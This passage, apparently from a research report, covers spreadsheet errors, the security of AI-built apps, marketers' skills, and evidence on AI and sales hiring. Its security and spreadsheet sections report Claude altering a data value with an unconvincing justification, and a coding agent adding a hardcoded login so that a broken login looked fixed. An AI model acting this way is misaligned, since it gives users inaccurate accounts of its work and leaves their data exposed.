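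A low error rate per cell is enough to produce such results. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, people made a mistake in 3.9% of cells on average. These mistakes compound, as an agent's errors do over several steps. If they are independent, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, and one that depends on 100 cells has a 98% chance.

Professional programmers make mistakes at similar rates. Large collections of code inspections in industry found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. The professionals' advantage is that software companies have other people inspect the code. A lone inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors, so inspections use teams of at least three. People checking spreadsheets find about 60% of the errors on average and are especially bad at noticing that something is missing. In one study, experienced users found no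 more errors than beginners did. Panko argues that people are overconfident because they remember the errors they fixed and never learn about the rest.

Companies have run on these spreadsheets anyway, so many of the errors must have been tolerable or caught before they did much harm. But the history suggests that marketers who build tools would gain more from learning to test them than from learning to write formulas or code more carefully.

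AI has greatly reduced errors in building spreadsheets. For *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) gave Claude five business problems in spring 2026, and the better Claude models built the formulas correctly every time. One problem was a bid for building a wall, which Panko had used in an experiment where people often forgot to include the number of workers or days.

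In the largest problem, however, Claude changed one of the data values, saying this made the calculation more stable. Grossman, who has expertise in optimization, didn't believe the explanation, but thought someone without that expertise might. The change affected only the sixth significant digit of the result, so it did no practical harm, but changing a price or discount could do a lot of harm. Grossman and Hsu expect large productivity gains for experienced analysts, but doubt the tool's value for beginners who can't evaluate its output.

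Better software can prevent some errors without making anyone more skilled. *Kale* (2026) describes four cases from a user study in which an experimental spreadsheet system eliminated errors that occurred at rates above 50% in an ordinary spreadsheet program. The system also introduced some new errors when two participants sorted their data, so software designed to prevent errors still needs testing.

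### Security and maintenance of AI-built tools

A faulty spreadsheet on a laptop can mislead its owner, but a faulty web application can also show customer records to strangers. Deng and colleagues studied applications made by "vibe coding", in which people describe software in plain language and an agent writes nearly all of it. They collected 9,041 open-source applications and audited a random 200 of those that were live on the web. AI agents looked for possible vulnerabilities, and two people confirmed each one.

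Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability, and about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. Even small applications, with up to 5,000 lines of code, had about two vulnerabilities each on average.

More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) involved a security rule that the user hadn't asked for and the agent hadn't applied, such as checking on the server whether a visitor may see a record. A marketer wouldn't notice the missing rule, because the tool looks the same without it. Another 8.4% came from repairs. In one application, the agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code, so the problem looked fixed to the user.

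An application can work well enough to publish and still be unsafe, as the 91% shows. But the figure isn't evidence that non-programmers with agents do worse than anybody else, because professional programmers may have built some of these applications, and the researchers didn't audit human-written applications in the same way.

A few extra words in the prompt can prevent many vulnerabilities. The researchers recreated 70 of the situations in which an agent had introduced a vulnerability, and ran each several times. With a short, ordinary prompt, the vulnerability came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0%. A more powerful model did no better than the mid-range one. In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability came back, the agent had recognized the risk but left the insecure code in place.

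The median vulnerable application had six vulnerabilities. If each had an independent 11% chance of returning, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one came back, compared with 83% under the ordinary prompt. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), which reports security weaknesses in several of seven early-stage products, recommends building automatic security scans into the tools. That would probably protect a marketing department better than a security course, because nobody would have to remember to ask for a scan.

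Employees' internal tools have already leaked data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items built with four popular platforms, and about 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including complete customer service conversations at a British cabinet supplier. Some platforms made applications public by default.

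The platforms dispute parts of this. Base44 said that two of the applications had been made public on purpose and that Red Access withheld the addresses Base44 would need to investigate the others. Replit said that public applications are meant to be accessible. Red Access also has a commercial interest in reporting security problems. But a cabinet supplier presumably didn't intend to publish its customers' complaints, and marketers can't be expected to change a setting they don't know exists.

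There is less evidence about maintenance, partly because most of these tools are new. In 85% of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected, the last recorded change came within 90 days of the first. Some may have been finished, some abandoned, and some were perhaps too recent to tell. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) describes a study of open-source projects that adopted a coding agent. Development sped up at first, but the code became more complex and stayed that way, and the added complexity was associated with slower work later. If that happens to projects with experienced maintainers, a marketer who has never read the code is unlikely to do better, unless agents get good at cleaning up their own code.

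### Where the lead-scoring tool needs an engineer

Suppose the gym software company had 6,000 leads last year, few enough for its salespeople to call them all, and 300 bought. The marketer gives Claude the first nine months of records and asks for a scoring tool, then tests the tool on the last three months, which contain 1,500 leads and 75 buyers. The 300 leads with the highest scores include 45 of the buyers. A random 300 would include about 15, so calling the highest-scoring leads instead would triple the salespeople's success rate.

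An engineer would know that a score can mistakenly rely on information recorded too late to be useful, but the marketer is well placed to catch this common mistake because they know when salespeople record it. Salespeople at this company fill in the "billing contact" field just before a gym signs, so almost every past buyer has one. A score that relies on this field would identify nearly all 75 buyers in the test but be useless for new leads, none of which has a billing contact yet.

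Judging the tool takes a little statistics. Only 5% of leads buy, so a tool that predicted that no gym would ever buy would be 95% accurate. A report from Claude that the tool is 95% accurate therefore doesn't show that the tool is useful. Counting the buyers among the tool's top 300 leads is a much better test, and it needs no programming.

The marketer can probably manage without an engineer as long as the tool stays on their laptop and only suggests whom to call first. That changes if the sales team asks for access and the agent offers to publish a web page with gym owners' names, phone numbers and sales notes. The marketer could open the page in a private browser window to check whether it asks for a login, but that wouldn't show whether the server gives the notes to anybody who requests them directly.

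The marketer could avoid most of this risk by writing only the scores back into the CRM, which already controls who sees what. An engineer or a technically skilled revenue operations specialist should still set up the connection, with a login that can only read leads and change the score field.

Six months later, an administrator renames the CRM field for the number of members. The tool treats the missing numbers as zeros and moves the largest gym chains to the bottom of the list, without showing an error message. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), which assesses AI-written code for construction safety, cites researchers who consider such silent failures a different kind of risk from visible errors. A salesperson might notice after a few weeks that no big chains have come up, but an engineer would have added an alert for a sudden rise in blank fields.

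| Part of the work | Is domain expertise enough? | What an engineer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a good lead | Yes | Little |
| Writing the code | Yes, with an agent | A review, if other people will rely on the tool |
| Choosing which fields to use | Usually | A warning about fields that salespeople fill in late |
| Testing on past leads | Yes, with some statistics | A check of the method (an analyst could do this too) |
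| Connecting to the CRM | Only for a manual export | A login with narrow permissions |
| Sharing the tool | No, if it shows customer data | A check of who can reach the data |
| Keeping it running | Partly | Alerts, backups and a way to undo changes |

An engineer is also more necessary if the tool acts on its own. A tool that suggests an order for phone calls can be wrong fairly often and still save time. One that automatically rejects low-scoring leads could turn away a chain of 200 gyms, and the company might never find out.

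### What should training cover?

Programming experience may make people better at checking an agent's code. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who build software by having AI write the code, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's strengths and weaknesses. But non-developers were more likely to give up on fixing an error because they couldn't understand the code, and only in their group did anyone say they never checked it before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it.

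People who spent more time coding without AI also checked AI-written code more often. Once the researchers took this and other habits into account, being a professional no longer predicted how often someone checked. Practice might teach people to check, or careful people might like to code for themselves, but a survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

A little technical knowledge can also backfire. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, a detailed prompt with technical instructions raised the rate of vulnerabilities from 25.7% to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A marketer who knows some programming terms may do better to describe the result they want and say that it must be safe to use with real customers.

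Some marketing degrees already teach a useful part of this. *When AI Wears Many Hats* (Narang, Sachdev and Liu, 2025) reviews 11 marketing courses at a large public university in the American Midwest. The university's marketing analytics elective teaches students to use the programming language R for problems such as predicting which customers will leave. That is almost the same problem as predicting which leads will buy, so a graduate of the course should be able to judge the gym tool's test results. The topics listed for four of the courses include survey design, prototyping and website development, but not software testing or security.

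Of the 14 instructors surveyed, nine used AI in their courses, mostly as a tool for tasks such as analyzing data. Twelve rated it highly effective at supporting critical thinking and work with the course material. The survey recorded teachers' impressions at one university and did not measure what students learned. Narang and colleagues also warn that students may become dependent on AI.

Most marketers and salespeople would probably find a short course on data and testing more useful than a full programming course. They could learn to set aside some old records for testing a tool, write down the right answers before looking at the tool's, check who can open a shared link, and recognize when to call an engineer. Anyone who wants to become a GTM engineer still has good reason to learn Python or SQL, since many postings for that job ask for them.

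### Does delegation erode the ability to check?

If people stop doing a task, they may lose the ability to tell whether an agent has done it well. Anthropic (2025) calls this the "paradox of supervision". In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said they used to explore every setting of a new tool but now ask AI how to use it. As a result, they can no longer answer colleagues' questions from memory. A senior engineer was less worried because they had learned to program "the hard way", but thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to keep improving.

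Others thought the worry was misplaced. One admitted that their skills were declining but expected to recover them if necessary. Another said that losing these skills would matter only if programming went back to the way it was, which they didn't expect. Some reported learning faster because they could try more ideas.

The interviews show that these engineers are worried about their skills, but nobody tested whether those skills had declined. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

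Most marketers have little programming skill to lose, but they could lose some of their knowledge of customers. That would be more serious, because this knowledge is the reason to let them build tools. A marketer who used to read 50 enquiries a day knew that gyms ask about cancellations every January. After two years of looking only at scores, the same marketer may not notice when the tool scores those enquiries wrongly.

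Using the tool can also hide its mistakes. If salespeople call only the gyms with high scores, the company never learns whether the others would have bought, and it will train next year's version of the tool on records with almost no sales to low-scoring gyms.

Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay sharp. The marketer could likewise score 20 new leads by hand each month before looking at the tool's scores. Salespeople could also call 20 low-scoring gyms chosen at random, which would be 5% of their calls if they make 400 a month. If several of those gyms buy, the tool is missing customers, and the marketer can ask them why they bought.

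## Are companies hiring fewer marketing and sales workers, and which ones?

Companies are probably hiring fewer inexperienced marketing and sales workers than they would without AI, but there is little sign that they are hiring fewer senior ones. The evidence is indirect because the best studies cover the whole economy or group salespeople with office clerks. Interest rates also rose steeply in the same years, so it is hard to estimate how much of the decline is due to AI.

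### Employment has held up better than entry-level hiring

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. The larger marketing and sales jobs fall into four of the groups:

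| Exposure to AI | Marketing and sales jobs |
|---|---|
| Highest | Marketing specialists and market research analysts, sales representatives for non-technical products, telemarketers, public relations specialists |
| Second highest | Marketing managers, sales managers, advertising managers, sales representatives for technical products |
| Middle | Shop salespeople |
| Second lowest | Cashiers, product demonstrators |

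Sales development representatives (SDRs) have no category of their own, but most would probably count as sales representatives or telemarketers.

Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed group rose about 4% over the same period. Companies have therefore not made mass cuts across the group, although employment in one exposed occupation, such as marketing specialists, could still have fallen.

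Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Their employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The difference comes mainly from hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them.

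How people use AI also seems to matter. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude (automated use), but not where they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work (collaborative use). Sales is hard to classify. In usage data from March 2025, sales representatives in wholesale and manufacturing were among the occupations with the most collaborative use, but in later data, sales managers were among those with the most automated use.

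Base pay changed much less than employment, but the data leave out commissions, which are a large part of many salespeople's income. A sales development representative with a $50,000 salary and $25,000 in commission could lose all of the commission, a third of their income, without any change in this measure.

Government surveys show a similar but weaker pattern. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among people in the most exposed occupations, although the data should reveal a relative increase of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The rate showed no such fall among people over 25. Young people who stay at university or take a different job don't count as unemployed, so hiring in exposed occupations could fall without unemployment rising.

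Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared their payroll data with a much larger government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. Software companies and marketing agencies belong to these industries, so the payroll data may be a better guide to their hiring than to hiring in the economy as a whole.

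### Following agents through share prices

These studies measure exposure to AI in general. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of agents.

The analysis starts with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The data are counts of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. If a model's response ends with a request to use a tool, such as a database search, its tokens count as agentic.

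| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

Agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew about 200-fold in the year to September 2026. Part of that came from the growth of OpenRouter's own business, since its total traffic grew about 23-fold. The study uses weekly growth in agentic tokens as its index of agent use.

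The next step was to estimate how each listed company's shares move with that index:

weekly share return = a + b × growth in agentic tokens + m × stock market return + error

Both returns are measured relative to a safe investment, and b is the company's exposure to agents. If a retailer's shares tend to beat the market in weeks when agent use jumps, b is positive. Health companies had the most negative average, with returns about 0.5% lower in weeks when growth in agent use was one standard deviation higher. Borri and colleagues estimated b from the previous 26 weeks, updated it monthly and put all companies on a common scale. If exposure follows a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average is more exposed than roughly 84% of the others.

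They then used employer names and lists of subsidiaries to match these companies to job ads that Lightcast collected between January 2022 and July 2026. They kept 1,784 companies that averaged at least eight ads a month in 2024. These companies posted 34.8 million ads, about 18% of the American total.

For each company, they compared the average number of ads a month in the next six months with the average in the previous three:

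posting growth = 100 × [ln(1 + later average) − ln(1 + earlier average)]

The study's main result is that one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 2.11% lower posting growth over six months, after adjusting for industry, size, profitability and other company characteristics. For the average company, that is the difference between posting 334 and 327 ads a month, or about 42 fewer ads in half a year. Over nine months, the difference in growth was 3.20%.

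### What happened after Claude Code 2.0

A company in trouble might have unusual share price moves and also stop hiring. To reduce this problem, Borri and colleagues looked at what happened after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of its coding agent, on September 29, 2025. They fixed each company's exposure at its value three days before the release, so investors' reactions to the release could not affect it.

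Over the next six months, companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.73% lower growth in job postings, with a margin of error from about 1.6% to 7.8%. From January 2024 until the release, exposure had no significant relationship with postings, so a long-running difference between the companies is a less likely explanation.

The estimates for the two groups that contain most marketing and sales jobs are smaller:

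| Ads | All months, next six months | Six months after Claude Code 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −2.11% | −4.73% |
| Sales and office | −1.62% | −2.67% |
| Management, business, science and arts | −1.15% | −2.27% |

A company that posts 100 sales and office job ads a month would post one to three fewer. The sales and office group includes cashiers and office clerks, while marketing managers and specialists are counted in the management and business group, so neither group's figure is specific to people who sell software or plan campaigns.

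All the group estimates after the release are smaller than the estimate for the total, which looks odd. This is probably because the formula adds 1 to every count, which makes changes in small numbers look smaller. For example, a fall from two ads to one is a drop of half, but adding 1 to each count turns it into a fall from three to two, a drop of a third.

Borri and colleagues also compared types of job after the release, this time adjusting for each company's exposure to AI in general:

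| Type of ad | Change in ads of this type | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.39% (not significant) | −4.54% |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.49% (not significant) | −4.87% |
| Junior titles | −4.97% | −3.69% |
| Expects use of AI tools | −0.17% (not significant) | −5.23% |

Senior jobs showed little response, but junior jobs did not fall significantly more than the rest. Most job ads are for positions that are neither junior nor senior. An account executive with three years' experience may therefore have as much reason to worry as a new sales development representative.

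The result for AI tools doesn't show that learning to use them protects anyone. Only 2.3% of the ads mentioned such tools, and the difference from other ads was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Companies may also have mentioned AI in ads for jobs they would have filled anyway.

Advertised wages did not fall, and at more exposed companies they rose by about 0.6% over six months, though this rise could easily be chance. Pay for a particular sales job could still have fallen, because a company that stops advertising its lowest-paid jobs raises its average advertised wage without paying anyone more.

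### What a share price can and cannot prove

Investors have good reason to work out which companies agents will affect, and their trades combine a lot of information that no survey collects. The exposure measure seems to reflect something about agents, since companies one standard deviation more exposed were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their financial reports over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%.

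A company's shares may rise in the same weeks as agent use even if the company hasn't given any work to an agent, because investors expect it to do so later or for an unrelated reason. Each estimate of exposure also uses at most 26 weeks of data, and the weeks before Claude Code 2.0 were a poor time to measure agent use. Agentic tokens fell by nearly half between May and June 2025, when the market was so small that a few large customers could have moved the index. Random noise would normally weaken the measured relationship between exposure and hiring, so it probably didn't create the result, but it makes the ranking of individual companies unreliable.

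The pattern across occupations casts more doubt on the idea that agents are doing salespeople's work. After the release, ads for production and transport jobs fell by 2.80%, slightly more than ads for sales and office jobs. Ads for occupations with many tasks that AI can do did not fall significantly more than ads for other occupations. Even if agents can't replace sales development representatives, exposed companies may have become more cautious about hiring in general, or expected agents to change their business in ways that task lists don't capture.

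On its own, exposure also accounts for only about 1% of the differences in posting growth between companies, so it is a poor predictor of whether any one employer will hire. Because the study compares companies with each other, it can't measure the total effect on jobs. If exposed companies advertise fewer sales jobs and their competitors advertise more, the total might not change.

### Companies that recruit people to introduce AI

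Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use a more direct sign of adoption, which is whether a company has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into its work or run it there. Many of the GTM engineers and coaches that marketing and sales departments recruit would probably qualify.

By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 American companies (3.7%) had posted such an ad, and these adopters had about 16% of the jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior employment at the adopters and the other companies. From early 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell relative to the others, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015 and continued to.

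The researchers also compared juniors with seniors inside each company, to remove the effect of anything that hit the whole company. Suppose junior jobs fall 4% and senior jobs grow 6% at adopters, while junior jobs grow 3% and senior jobs grow 4% at other companies. Juniors fall behind seniors by ten points at adopters and by one point at other companies, so the estimated effect is nine points. The real estimate was also about 9%. A bad year for the company can't explain this result unless it hurts juniors more than seniors.

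The decline came mostly from slower hiring, which most companies in Anthropic's interview study also reported. Junior employment fell more in occupations more exposed to AI. Companies that adopted AI removed exposed tasks from junior job ads in particular, which fits wider evidence that employers are redesigning jobs as well as advertising different ones.

A company that has decided to employ fewer juniors may recruit a GTM engineer as part of the same plan, so hiring the engineer doesn't necessarily cause the sales department to stop hiring SDRs. Companies can also use a lot of AI without advertising for an integrator. This would put some AI adopters in the comparison group and make the effect look smaller.

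It is also unclear why junior hiring began to fall so early, since few companies could have automated much junior work by the first months of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work soon. If those employers were too optimistic about AI, some of the junior jobs could come back.

The study's only evidence on marketing is an anecdote from a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, in which an executive at the recruiting firm Hirewell said that marketing agencies had "all but stopped requesting entry-level staff". Recruiters see such changes early, but they wouldn't see beginners whom agencies hire directly.

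### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that most of this decline has little to do with AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and might prefer that explanation, but their argument about timing is good.

Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job ads in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve had just begun to raise interest rates, which rose by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially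 sensitive to borrowing costs. A software company that can no longer raise money cheaply may well stop hiring sales development representatives, whether or not it uses an AI agent.

A hiring freeze also shrinks the youngest age group. Suppose a profession has 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 300. Older groups keep their size because younger colleagues move into them. The payroll data could therefore show a 25% fall among young workers even if employers treated every age alike.

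Iscenko and Curto Millet add that junior and senior job ads in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. Swedish data also support their argument. Sweden's central bank raised interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's release, and researchers writing in ProMarket used the gap to separate the effects of the two events. They found little evidence that ChatGPT had reduced job ads.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their later payroll analysis, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed this figure. Some work that is very sensitive to interest rates, such as construction,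 has little exposure to AI. However, the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how much the 2022 rate rises hurt software companies.

The age arithmetic is less of a problem for Hosseini and Lichtinger because they classify workers by job seniority. They also tested whether junior employment at companies adopting AI responds more to unexpected changes in interest rates, and found no evidence that it does.

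Some of the fall reverses an earlier boom. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline returned it to its 2018 and 2019 level by late 2022. Earlier overhiring can explain those 13 points but not the further decline of about 17.

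Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to nine points and was only weakly significant. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would reduce hiring in office jobs even without AI. But AI may be best at the kind of work people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

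Interest rates are probably the main reason hiring fell in 2022 but a weak explanation for a gap that widened between July 2025 and June 2026, long after rates had peaked. The job ads in Iscenko and Curto Millet's study end in August 2025, a month before Claude Code 2.0, so the study can't show whether agents have affected hiring since then.

### AI companies are hiring salespeople

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make AI agents, are looking for more salespeople. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in the year to March 2026, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. By then, these jobs were the largest category at both companies, well ahead of research.

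Much of the growth was in technical jobs that help customers use AI, such as forward-deployed engineers. Their share of openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. The share for other sales jobs also rose, from 12% to 20% at Anthropic and from 7% to 11% at OpenAI, so neither company is simply replacing salespeople with engineers. Junior hiring in Anthropic's non-technical departments had held steady.

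This is decent evidence that good agents don't remove the need for salespeople when a company has many new customers to win. It is weak evidence about other companies, because few have demand growing that fast. The numbers are also small. Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply that OpenAI had about 700 open positions, roughly 200 of them in sales and related work. The companies in Borri and colleagues' study post nearly 600,000 ads a month in total, so a 1% fall would remove about 6,000 ads a month.

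An open position may also lead to one hire, ten or none. And if the products these salespeople sell let other companies manage with smaller sales teams, sales jobs could grow at AI companies while declining elsewhere.

### The SDR job as a way into sales

Many account executives started as sales development representatives (SDRs). The meetings they booked with possible customers covered their salaries while they learned to sell by talking to hundreds of people, who mostly said no. Agents can now do much of the research and writing that helped justify paying beginners while they learned.

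The SDR job was still common in the summer of 2025, when Poyar's count implied nearly 12,000 postings. But a company that keeps some SDRs may still not have enough to fill its senior jobs. Suppose it employs ten at $80,000 each, who book 1,200 meetings a year, and it promotes three of them annually. If four SDRs with an agent can book the same number of meetings, the company saves $480,000 before the cost of the agent. To keep promoting three a year, it would have to promote SDRs after an average of 16 months instead of 40.

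A company could recruit experienced account executives from competitors instead of promoting its own sales development representatives (SDRs). Even if each recruit costs $50,000 a year more than a promoted SDR, hiring three adds only $150,000 to the first year's costs. It makes sense for any one company to leave the training to its competitors, but they can't all do this, because someone has to train the people they recruit.

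The cut could do lasting damage if sales depends on knowledge that people get only from practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on such knowledge, while young workers did worse in occupations that rely on book learning. An SDR can read the price list in an afternoon but needs longer to learn to recognize when a customer who keeps asking about price is really worried about their boss.

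The remaining SDRs might learn faster. If an agent takes over enough research to raise their time with customers from 10 to 20 hours a week, they would reach 1,000 hours in about one year instead of two. That depends on their employers giving them more customer conversations. At the companies Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, juniors lost tasks that AI could do but did not measurably take on senior tasks.

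Employers could replace the old training in several ways, but all would cost more than a job that paid for itself. For example, a beginner could sit in on an account executive's calls, prepare the proposals and gradually take over part of the conversation. If this takes five hours a week of a colleague's time, at $100 an hour, it adds about $25,000 a year. The company loses that investment if the beginner leaves, so it might offer a bonus for staying two years.

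Small deals used to give new salespeople good practice, but an agent like Anthropic's now completes many of them without a salesperson. Beginners could review the agent's conversations instead, which would show them a wide range of customers. But reading a transcript doesn't teach anybody to stay calm when a customer gets angry. Beginners can get some practice responding to simulated customers, though these are a poor substitute for real ones.

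People can also enter sales from customer support or marketing operations, where they learn the product and hear complaints. GTM engineering is less useful as an entry route because many GTM engineers started as SDRs. Companies that stop hiring SDRs may therefore find it harder to recruit the engineers who build their agents.

A sales department could also reserve some real customers for beginners. If it gets 2,000 enquiries a month, it could send a random 10% to a junior salesperson and the rest to the agent. At half an hour per enquiry, the junior would get about 23 hours of practice a week. Because the split is random, the department could also compare the two groups' results to see how much the agent adds.
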